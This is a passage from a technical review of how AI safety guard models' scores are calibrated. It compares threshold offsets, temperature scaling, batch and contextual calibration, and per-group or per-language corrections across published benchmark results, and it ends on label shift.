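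Barrios and Barrios measured the same pattern on real scores. They tested 14 open models with up to 9.7 billion parameters on image-and-text safety benchmarks. On 1,200 cases, half of them unsafe, setting the threshold at the batch average raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 69.8 to 76.9 percent. The best possible single threshold would have given 79.0 percent. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, accuracy was 79.0 percent with the batch-average threshold and would have been 79.1 percent with the best possible one.

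Batch calibration helped less when 10 percent of the cases were unsafe. Among models that ranked cases reasonably well, it typically recovered 31 percent of the possible improvement on this benchmark, down from 66 percent. On another benchmark, the typical share fell from 18 percent to below zero, meaning the correction made decisions worse. When every case in a batch was unsafe, a filter that averaged the two models' scores flagged only about half of them.

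Removing only part of the estimated prior can limit the damage. The system in *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) keeps a running average of its own outputs and divides them by that average raised to the power 0.75, which multiplies the offset by 0.75. The developers chose that power using labelled data, and they report that the correction still lowers accuracy when the true mix of labels is extreme.

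Another approach, the EM algorithm, assumes that the model's prior is known and estimates the share of harmful texts instead. It corrects the probabilities using a first guess at the share, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats. For the made-up guard above, it would settle on the correct 2 percent. But *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that a miscalibrated model can lead EM to the wrong share, however many texts are used. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, the estimate got worse as calibration did, but it stayed much closer to the true share than with no correction. In a harder test on real model scores, Barrios and Barrios found that EM didn't help with their all-unsafe batches.

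Labelling a small random sample of traffic avoids the problem. If 10 of 500 labelled texts are harmful, the operator has a rough estimate of $\pi$ and can solve the equation above using all the unlabelled scores.

### General-purpose models with opposite leans

*Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology published in July 2026, shows how large these leans can be. It takes 198 to 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and benign texts. The texts range from jailbreak prompts to moral judgements and insults aimed at social groups. Each model had to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) not to flag it. Hu read the raw score from the logits of the two letters, then fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

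| Model | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |

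On average, the models were 94 percent confident and right 74 percent of the time. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the strongest lean, had the largest error after scaling. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors before scaling but missed more than half of the harmful texts, so an operator who checked only ECE would not have noticed the problem.

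The paper doesn't fit an offset to any of these models, but its other figures allow an estimate of what an offset could achieve. The third column of the next table shows how often each model was wrong on the half of the texts where it was most confident. The last column is calculated from the rates of false alarms and misses, assuming that harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Under that assumption, the best threshold is midway between the two average scores.

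| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong in the most confident half | Estimated error with the best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 8% | 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 25% | 28% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence figures support a more optimistic estimate than the normal curves. The model flags 88 percent of all texts, so most verdicts in its most confident half must be "unsafe". If all of them are, an offset that keeps these flags and drops the rest would be wrong on 33 percent of texts. Even if that half includes as many correct "safe" verdicts as possible, the error would be at most 41 percent. An offset would therefore help, but a filter that is wrong about a third of the time is still poor. For OLMo-2-7B, the same reasoning gives an error of about 25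 percent if its most confident verdicts are nearly all "safe".

By this estimate, an offset would gain at most two points for Gemma and the two Qwen models. Either their errors are already split fairly evenly between wrong "safe" and wrong "unsafe" labels, or they separate the texts well enough that the threshold matters little. Sending the half of the texts on which they are less confident to human reviewers would help far more. Gemma's error rate on the texts that remain automated, for example, would fall from 17 to 8 percent.

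Part of the lean comes from the answer format. Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "don't flag", and tested four of the models on three benchmarks. On a set of moral judgements, the swap cut the share of harmful texts that OLMo-2-7B missed from 80 percent to 2 percent, but raised the share of benign texts it flagged from 3 percent to 73 percent. A preference for one letter is purely a prior, because it has nothing to do with the text. If the preference adds a constant to the raw score in one order and subtracts the same constant in the other, averaging the two scores cancels it without any labelled examples.

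In one case, the swap did more than move a threshold, because it lowered both false alarms and misses, which no offset can do. On a set of prompts that includes jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate fell from 68 to 36 percent and its miss rate fell from 21 to 12 percent.

A model's lean can also vary with the kind of text. OLMo-2-7B missed 94 percent of the harmful texts in BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies, and flagged 7 percent of the benign ones. On Aegis it missed 21 percent of harmful texts and flagged 41 percent of benign ones, so an offset that corrected its lean towards "safe" on BeaverTails would make it flag even more benign texts on Aegis. Llama-3.1-8B is a better candidate for a single correction because it leaned towards "unsafe" on all seven benchmarks.

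Hu also ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had trained to reason before answering. It flagged 16.5 percent of benign texts and missed 20.8 percent of harmful ones, for an error rate of about 19 percent. Further training had therefore removed the lean and improved discrimination, although this was a single run.

These general-purpose models date from 2023 to early 2025. Hu compared them with four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgements. The guards leaned less towards "unsafe", and two leaned heavily towards "safe".

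| Guard | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| *General-purpose average* | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma look like candidates for a positive offset, but their misses may have different causes. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu attributes many of its misses to harms outside that policy. Lowering the threshold won't reliably catch those, because distinguishing them from benign texts was never part of ShieldGemma's task. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks named after them, which somewhat inflates their results.

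### Nine guard models before and after correction

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of offsets on guard models. They tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on nine guards from 2023 and 2024, using twelve datasets. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on every dataset. For contextual calibration the blank input was a single space, and for batch calibration the batch was the whole test set. The table gives the average ECE in percent over seven prompt datasets and four response datasets. The twelfth dataset, which contains jailbreak attacks, is not included in these averages.

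| Guard | Prompts: none | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Responses: none | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
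| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| *Average* | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

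Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it improved five of the six guards, and temperature scaling for responses, where it improved eight of nine. The gains are small, however. Contextual calibration lowered the five guards' prompt error by 0.2 to 2.9 points but raised WildGuard's by 9.7.

WildGuard gives a blank prompt (a single space) a 99.5 percent probability of being safe, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to every raw score. At a threshold of 0.5, the corrected guard flags any prompt whose original probability of being unsafe was above half a percent. As a result, the ECE falls from 4.4 to 0.2 percent and from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but rises from 19.8 to 39.0 percent on ToxicChat, where 87 percent of prompts are benign.

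MD-Judge had the lowest calibration error on responses before any correction, and all three methods raised it. Contextual calibration raised it the most, nearly tripling the average ECE, even though its offset for this guard was only 2.1. MD-Judge wasn't generally overconfident, so many of its scores were close enough to the threshold for a modest shift to matter.

Batch calibration failed mainly because of the label mix. Two prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and a set from HarmBench, contain no benign prompts, so the method pulls correct "unsafe" verdicts towards 50 percent. These two datasets account for 94 percent of the rise in WildGuard's prompt error. On SafeRLHF, which has equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, MD-Judge's ECE fell slightly, from 9.4 to 8.3 percent. On another set of replies, of which only 17 percent are unsafe, it rose from 7.7 to 22.9 percent. Liu and colleagues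 also suggest that a shift in the labels explains the failure.

The classifiers' error rates show their leans more clearly than ECE does, because ECE based on confidence can miss a lean entirely. Llama Guard 2 leaned towards "safe" on ToxicChat, where it flagged 3 percent of benign prompts and missed 63 percent of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 also leaned clearly towards "safe" on BeaverTails, where it flagged 4 percent of benign replies and missed 46 percent of harmful ones. But it leaned towards "unsafe" on replies from HarmBench, where it flagged 35 percent of benign ones and missed only 4 percent of harmful ones. Contextual calibration added 4.4 to Llama Guard 3's score on both datasets, which lowered its ECE from 32.3 to 21.9 percent on BeaverTails but raised it from 27.2 to 39.7 percent on HarmBench.

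On the twelfth dataset, contextual calibration cut the average ECE for jailbreak prompts from 51 to 44 percent. This is weaker support than it seems, because the prompts were written to elicit harmful replies, so almost any shift towards "unsafe" would lower the ECE. WildGuard's F1 on these prompts was already 92.8 percent, with an ECE of 34.9 percent.

Temperature scaling worked better when the labelled examples came from the same source as the test data. For three versions of Llama Guard on one prompt dataset, fitting the temperature on 100 such examples cut the ECE by between 4 and 9 points, while fitting it on XSTest cut the ECE by less than 3. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, lowered the error of Llama Guard 2 and 3 even further on those prompts. But on replies from the same collection it more than doubled the error of both, while temperatures fitted on same-source examples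 lowered the error of all three guards. Liu and colleagues didn't fit an offset to those 100 examples, although that would have needed no extra labels.

### Newer guards and the effect of the prompt

The problem still occurs in guards from 2025 and 2026. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard ranks texts very well but has a much higher ECE than their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and makes more mistakes with over 90 percent confidence. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the guards they tested, at 8.75 percent. It models harmful and benign texts separately and compares how well a text fits each. This comparison comes close to the likelihood ratio, so an operator could in principle add the prior afterwards instead of guessing which prior is built into the model.

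*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that scaling with a single temperature reduces the ECE of a label-only guard from 4.3 to 1.5 percent. An offset has little to correct in such a guard. The reasoning guard in the same comparison gives nearly all its scores at zero or one, and it keeps only about a tenth of its recall when limited to flagging 1 percent of benign inputs. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes milder clustering in general-purpose models used without training examples, whose scores often take only a handful of values. An offset then moves either no texts across the threshold or a whole group at once.

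A model's prior depends partly on its instructions, so changing them can undo a correction. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven general-purpose vision-language models the same safety question in 15 different wordings. The probability of "unsafe" for a single input had an average standard deviation of 16 to 30 percentage points across wordings. An offset can't remove the part of that variation that differs from input to input.

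Batch calibration, also tested on one wording, lowered the log loss in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset but lowered the ECE in only 5, even though the inputs were fairly evenly mixed, with about 40 percent unsafe. The models were heavily overconfident, which shifting the scores does not correct. Corrections fitted to about 8,000 labelled examples did far better. On test data from the same source, choosing the best wording and correction together gave an average log loss of 0.55, compared with 1.22 for a randomly chosen wording without correction and 0.67 for assigning every input the same probability.

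Weng and colleagues also report recall at a nearly fixed false-positive rate, setting each threshold to flag at most 5 percent of safe training inputs. With the wording that had the lowest uncorrected log loss, the classifier caught 17.2 percent of unsafe test inputs, with 5.4 percent false positives. With the wording chosen for its recall, it caught 30.7 percent, with 5.9 percent false positives, and applying an offset or positive slope to the first wording's scores could not have closed that gap.

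The first wording did badly because raw log loss is a poor measure of how well a prompt ranks inputs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the wording with the best raw log loss had an AUROC of 0.43 on the training data, worse than chance, while the typical wording reached 0.76. The selected wording produced more mistakes but gave them less confident scores, which kept its log loss low. Engineers are much less likely to choose a prompt for its low confidence if they correct the scores for every candidate wording before comparing log loss.

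## Errors that depend on the kind of text

An offset moves every score by the same amount, so it can't repair a guard model that scores some kinds of text too high and others too low. Such a model can still pass an ordinary calibration check, because the errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

### Two biases that cancel

The guard in the running example gives benign texts an average raw score of 6 and harmful ones an average of 18. Suppose it screens two equally large groups of texts, each half harmful, and its scores are 3 points too high for group A and 3 points too low for group B. Group A might be texts that mention a religion or nationality, and group B might be texts in a language that was rare in the training data.

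Fitting Platt scaling to all the traffic together gives a slope of about 0.27 and an offset of −3.2. The errors of +3 and −3 cancel, so a raw score of 12 still corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, as it would without either bias. Across all the traffic, the corrected probabilities match the true frequencies to within one percentage point at every score. But a text with a corrected probability of 50 percent has a 27 percent chance of being harmful if it comes from group A and a 73 percent chance if it comes from group B.

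Fitting each group separately gives both a slope of 1/3, with offsets of −5 for group A and −3 for group B. The table compares the two approaches at a threshold of 0.5.

| Correction | A: benign flagged | A: harmful missed | B: benign flagged | B: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all texts | 31% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| One per group | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Within each group, the AUROC is 0.92 before and after rescaling. Across all traffic, it rises from 0.90 to 0.92 because rescaling can change how texts from different groups rank relative to each other. At an overall false positive rate of 5 percent, recall rises from 56 to 64 percent across all traffic and from 37 to 64 percent in group B.

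### One correction per cluster

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured how unevenly a single threshold can work. Instead of a guard model, they used a detector that learns only from safe texts. It uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to convert a language model's internal activations at the last token of a reply into a short list of active features. It then sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. A new text's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. This score measures how unusual the text is rather than the difference between two label logits, but slopes, offsets and thresholds work on it in the same way.

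For one model, LLaMA3-8B, a single threshold flagged 5 percent of safe texts overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, 71 had no safe text above the threshold. In those clusters, a harmful text could be farther from the centre than every safe text and still go unflagged. In 7 other clusters, the threshold flagged more than half of the safe texts.

The remedy is a separate slope and offset for each cluster. If $s(x)$ is the score of text $x$ and $c(x)$ is its cluster, the corrected score is

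$$g(x) = a_{c(x)}\,s(x) + b_{c(x)}$$

Suppose one text scores 40 in a cluster where safe texts average 50, and another scores 20 in a cluster where safe texts average 5. Any global correction with a positive slope keeps the first text above the second. Subtracting each cluster's safe average gives −10 and 15, which ranks the second text higher. This correction can change the order because it uses each text's cluster as well as its score.

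Many clusters contain few labelled texts or none, so Chen and colleagues first fit one global slope and offset, $a_0$ and $b_0$, to all the labels. Each cluster then minimises

$$\sum_{i \text{ in cluster } c} w_i\,\ell_i(a,b) + \lambda\big[(a-a_0)^2+(b-b_0)^2\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log loss for text $i$. The weights $w_i$ make up for the fact that the labelled sample contains a larger share of safe texts than of harmful ones. A cluster with no labels keeps the global correction, and one with many labels can move far from it. The slope may be negative, because in some clusters the harmful texts lie closer to the centre than the safe ones.

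The table shows results for six language models. The test included harmful texts, safe texts like those the detector had learned from, and safe texts from two unfamiliar sources. The last two columns use a threshold that flags 5 percent of the familiar safe texts.

| Model | AUROC | Harmful texts caught | Unfamiliar benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 → 0.986 | 0% → 97% | 92% → 0.2% |
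| Ministral-8B | 0.522 → 0.973 | 5% → 84% | 73% → 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 → 0.978 | 14% → 91% | 16% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 → 0.985 | 0% → 98% | 83% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 → 0.969 | 30% → 78% | 12% → 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 → 0.962 | 0.4% → 68% | 62% → 2.6% |

These gains are very large, partly because the detector started from a poor baseline. It flags unfamiliar text of any kind, so it performed badly on benign text from the two new sources. Against familiar safe texts alone, its AUROC for LLaMA3-8B was already 0.937, averaged over three kinds of harmful text. The labelled benign examples also came from the same two sources as the test texts.

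Much of the improvement may come from the way harmful and benign texts fell into different clusters. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 clusters held half of the harmful texts, and 1 to 3 other clusters held half of the unfamiliar benign ones. One LLaMA3-8B cluster contained 60,372 harmful texts and only 510 familiar safe ones. An offset that flags nearly everything in that cluster does very well on this test, but an operator with a different mix of traffic could not rely on it.

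The results in the table used labels for 1 percent of the harmful texts (about 3,100), 1 percent of the unfamiliar benign texts (about 540), and half of the familiar benign texts. With only about ten labelled harmful texts and ten labelled unfamiliar benign ones, the AUROC still rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. But Chen and colleagues warn that with so few labels, the correction can lower the AUROC if all the benign texts are familiar, since the detector already handles those well.

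A group's offset also reflects the share of harmful texts in that group, which some operators won't want. Suppose the guard in the running example has no bias, but half of one group's texts are harmful and only 2 percent of another's. If each group's scores are calibrated separately, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to raw thresholds of 12 for the first group and 23.7 for the second. The filter then flags 16 percent of benign texts in the first group and 0.2 percent in the second, so harmless users are flagged more often when others in their group write more harmful texts. An operator who wants equal false-positive rates should instead set each group's threshold from its benign texts. For this unbiased guard, that gives both groups the same raw threshold.

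### When nobody has defined the groups

A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that Meta uses to approach multicalibration without a list of groups. An engineer supplies the original score and features of each case, such as the user's country or age. The method then fits a set of small decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are wrong, and corrects the log-odds there. Because correcting some cases can introduce errors in others, it repeats this in rounds until the log loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, the method keeps the original score.

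Meta tested the method in live experiments on 27 production classifiers that already used Platt scaling. The method did significantly better on 24 of them. The area under the precision-recall curve also rose on 24, which applying the same slope and offset to every score could not have achieved. The area rose from 0.53 to 0.66 on one model, but only from 0.627 to 0.635 on another.

In a separate test on 120 other production models, the median reduction in ECE was 54 percent, but the median increase in AUROC was only 0.17 percent. For a typical model, the errors that varied between groups distorted the probabilities much more than the ranking. These were general classifiers for Meta's products, not guard models, and a guard model whose scores depend heavily on certain words might gain more.

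### Languages, dialects and identity terms

Language is an obvious way to group texts, and an operator can usually detect it automatically. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version, test suites that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. The benign texts resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. The AUROC measures how well each system ranked the hateful statements above the benign texts.

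| System and language | Benign flagged | Hateful missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, French | 42% | 54% | 0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier, Portuguese | 58% | 25% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |

The toxicity classifier, a smaller model that is not a guard, tends to score text higher in some languages than in others. Its typical score for a benign text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, a difference of about 5 in log-odds. A separate offset for each language could make the false-positive rates equal, but the classifier would still perform poorly in both languages because its rankings are close to chance.

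Qwen3Guard flagged 37 percent of the hateful statements in Arabic and 29 percent of the benign ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Using an offset to lower the threshold would catch more hate speech mainly by flagging more of everything. Individual native-speaking annotators could usually tell the two classes apart, averaging 86 percent over them in Arabic and 92 percent in Hindi.

Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion one raised AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and left it at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Hindi also had the lowest false-positive rate of all the languages, so an operator who looked only at that rate would miss the problem. Qwen3Guard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so these figures may understate how well it does its usual job.

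*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open multilingual guard, reports false positives and misses separately for each language, because a high F1 in English can hide a much lower one in other languages. The problem also arises outside safety classification. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), language models made routine decisions about requests in many languages. Keeping errors to at most 5 percent of accepted decisions required a confidence threshold of 0.52 in English, but the required threshold ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across all the languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a separate calibration sample for each language.

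Dialect can affect scores within one language. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as more toxic. Identity terms can have a similar effect. In an example from *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, while Gemma-2-9B did not.

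A correction for each dialect would only be as fair as the labels used to fit it. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. If annotators without that information supply the labels, the fitted offset will reproduce their bias. A single offset would also adjust every message in a dialect by the same amount, even though the same slur can be an insult in one message and a friendly greeting in another.

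### The cost in labels

Comparing error rates across many groups can suggest differences that don't exist. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages. If an operator tests it on 100 texts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average, by chance alone. With 400 texts per language, the expected gap is still 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the others takes about 200 texts per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

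These numbers apply separately to false positives and misses. If 2 percent of the traffic is harmful, an operator has to label about 100,000 randomly sampled messages to find 200 harmful ones in each of ten languages. Deliberately collecting harmful examples requires much less labelling, but the operator then has to correct the offset for the true share of harmful texts.

Meta's method limits how finely its trees can divide the data by requiring $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \ge 20$ in every branch, where $p_i$ is the current probability for text $i$. A branch could meet this requirement with 80 texts scored 0.5, but would need about 1,000 texts scored 0.02. This prevents a large correction based on a small set of low-scoring texts that happens to contain no harmful ones. However, a small language community with little harmful traffic may never get its own correction.

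### Scores stuck at zero or one

Correcting each group of texts separately works only if the scores distinguish between texts within the group. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate because nearly all its scores were zero or one.

A made-up guard shows how such a loss can happen. It scores 85 percent of harmful texts and 10 percent of benign ones at exactly 1, and all the others at 0. Rescaling with any slope $a$ and offset $b$ turns these two scores into $a+b$ and $b$, so a threshold can separate the two groups but can't divide either. To flag only 1 percent of benign texts, the operator would have to pick a tenth of the texts that scored 1 at random, which would cut recall from 85 percent to 8.5 percent.

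Any correction that uses only the score, whether it is a straight line or a curve, gives two texts with the same score the same output, so it can't separate them. Using a different correction for each cluster can separate them only if they belong to different clusters.

The operator should first check whether the software rounded the scores at the last step. If so, reading the logits at higher precision may restore the scores' order, as it did for the search models discussed earlier. This is less promising for a reasoning guard, because its written reasoning has usually already determined the verdict. Generating the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would still give zero or one in most cases, because only 2.5 percent of verdicts on text and 7.8 percent of those on images changed when the researcher resampled the reasoning.

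### Scoring without written reasoning

One way to get a graded score is to skip the reasoning. ResponseGuard, the label-only guard in the same paper, has 2 billion parameters and processes the request, the reply and any image in a single pass. It compares its internal representation of them with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content. The log-odds are limited to between −10 and 10, and the soft comparison allows intermediate values. ResponseGuard was trained on the same 123,093 examples as the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard, but without the written reasoning.

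| Measure | Reasoning guard | ResponseGuard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on replies | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| F1 on prompts | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| Time per verdict | 10.1 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The gap on prompts came mostly from images. ResponseGuard's graded scores also help in deciding which cases people should review. Sending the less confident half of cases to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. There is no good way to choose that half when nearly all of a guard's scores are at zero or one.

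However, the two guards have different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reasoning. The comparison also omits ResponseGuard's recall at the 1 percent limit, where the reasoning guard did badly. ResponseGuard's errors also depend on the type of input, with average precision falling from 81.7 percent on text to 67.7 percent on images, and recall from 87.1 to 81.9 percent. An offset for images could raise one of these figures but would probably lower the other.

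### Comparing how well each label explains the text

Most guards predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard, the model by Lek and colleagues, instead measures how well each label predicts the text:

$$s = \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe}) - \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})$$

To estimate the first term, the method hides about 15 percent of the tokens and calculates how probable they are given the remaining tokens and the label "unsafe". It does this for three random selections of tokens, then repeats the process with the label "safe", so each verdict takes six passes instead of one. The aim is to make the score depend on the whole text instead of a few alarming words.

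Lek and colleagues used the same trained weights on five datasets to compare the two labels and to predict the label directly. Comparing the labels gave an average area under the precision-recall curve of 91.6 percent, versus 88.9 percent for direct prediction, and an average F1 about 4 points higher. The gain in area must come from a better ranking. But the training had prepared the model for comparing labels, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage.

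LLaDA-Guard's advantage over other guards is less clear. It had the best average F1 at a threshold of 0.5, at 84.9 percent compared with 82.8 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard ranked texts better, with an area under the curve of 94.1 percent compared with 92.7 percent. Some of LLaDA-Guard's lead in F1 therefore reflects where 0.5 falls on each guard's scale, and an operator might close that part of the gap by adding an offset to Qwen3Guard's scores.

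The results on harmless prompts with alarming wording bear more directly on text-dependent errors. LLaDA-Guard passed 87.9 percent of these prompts, compared with 80.2 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version passed 98.0 percent, but it also missed a great many harmful texts elsewhere, so its pass rate means little without its recall.

A reply's score can also depend too much on the prompt before it. Lek and colleagues attached 250 safe replies first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, because they use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. An operator may therefore be able to fix this error by rewriting the instructions.

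### Retraining on the kinds of text that fail

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard to handle formats it had rarely seen. They presented each of 1,000 labelled safety cases in several forms, such as a single prompt, a longer conversation or a log of actions by an AI agent. The training rewarded the model for giving similar internal representations to different versions of the same case. It also penalised confidence that did not match the model's accuracy across those versions, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence.

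The first two tests below used agent logs and web-agent behaviour under a written policy, and the third used policies supplied by users.

| Test | F1 before | F1 after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.8% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 7.9% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3% | 64.8% | 41.4% | 10.0% |
| DynaBench | 56.7% | 74.9% | 39.5% | 5.9% |

Adding the new formats lowered the guard's average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies by only 0.35 points. Training on the new formats without the two special objectives raised the average F1 on the three tests from 23.6 to 55.7 percent, and the full method raised it to 68.7 percent.

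Pham and colleagues also tried replacing the confidence penalty with corrections after training. The average ECE was 30.0 percent without either. Temperature scaling lowered it to 18.5 percent, contextual calibration to 15.3 percent, and the penalty to 7.9 percent. The average F1 stayed within about a point across these versions, so the large gain in F1 came from the rest of the retraining.

It is uncertain how much of that gain required retraining. An F1 of 4.3 percent can mean that a guard can't recognise the harmful cases, or that it ranks them well but almost never scores one above 0.5. Fitting an offset to the original guard on each format would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Pham and colleagues didn't include that test. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples of a new format can run it in seconds, and can also calculate the AUROC on that format. If the AUROC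 is high, a separate offset may be enough. If it is close to 0.5, the labels are better used for retraining.

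## Whether a fitted correction survives a change of traffic

An engineer fits a slope and an offset to last month's labelled messages and applies them to next month's. By then, the operator may have signed a new customer, changed its policy, or edited the guard model's instructions. The slope and offset remain correct only if a given score still corresponds to the same chance of harm. Whether the engineer can correct them without new labels depends on what has changed.

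### Three kinds of change

In the running example, the correction $z/3 - 4$ is exact when half the texts are harmful. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps this correction and a threshold of 0.5 (a raw score of 12) while one thing changes. The new customer is a security company whose staff ask harmless questions about malware, which raises the average benign score from 6 to 9. The relaxed policy allows half of the texts it used to ban, regardless of their scores.

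| Change | Benign flagged | Harmful caught | True chance of harm at a stated 50% | Correction now needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% | 50% | $z/3 - 4$ |
| Prevalence falls to 2% | 16% | 84% | 2% | $z/3 - 7.9$ |
| New mix of benign texts | 31% | 84% | 41% | $z/4 - 3.4$ |
| Relaxed policy | 39% | 84% | 25% | Halve the old probability |

An offset can follow the fall in prevalence exactly. Harmful texts still score like harmful texts and benign ones like benign ones, so the false-positive rate and recall don't move. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift and show how to estimate the new prevalence without new labels. If the filter had recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ on the old traffic, and now flags a share $q$ of all texts, then

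$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi) f \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

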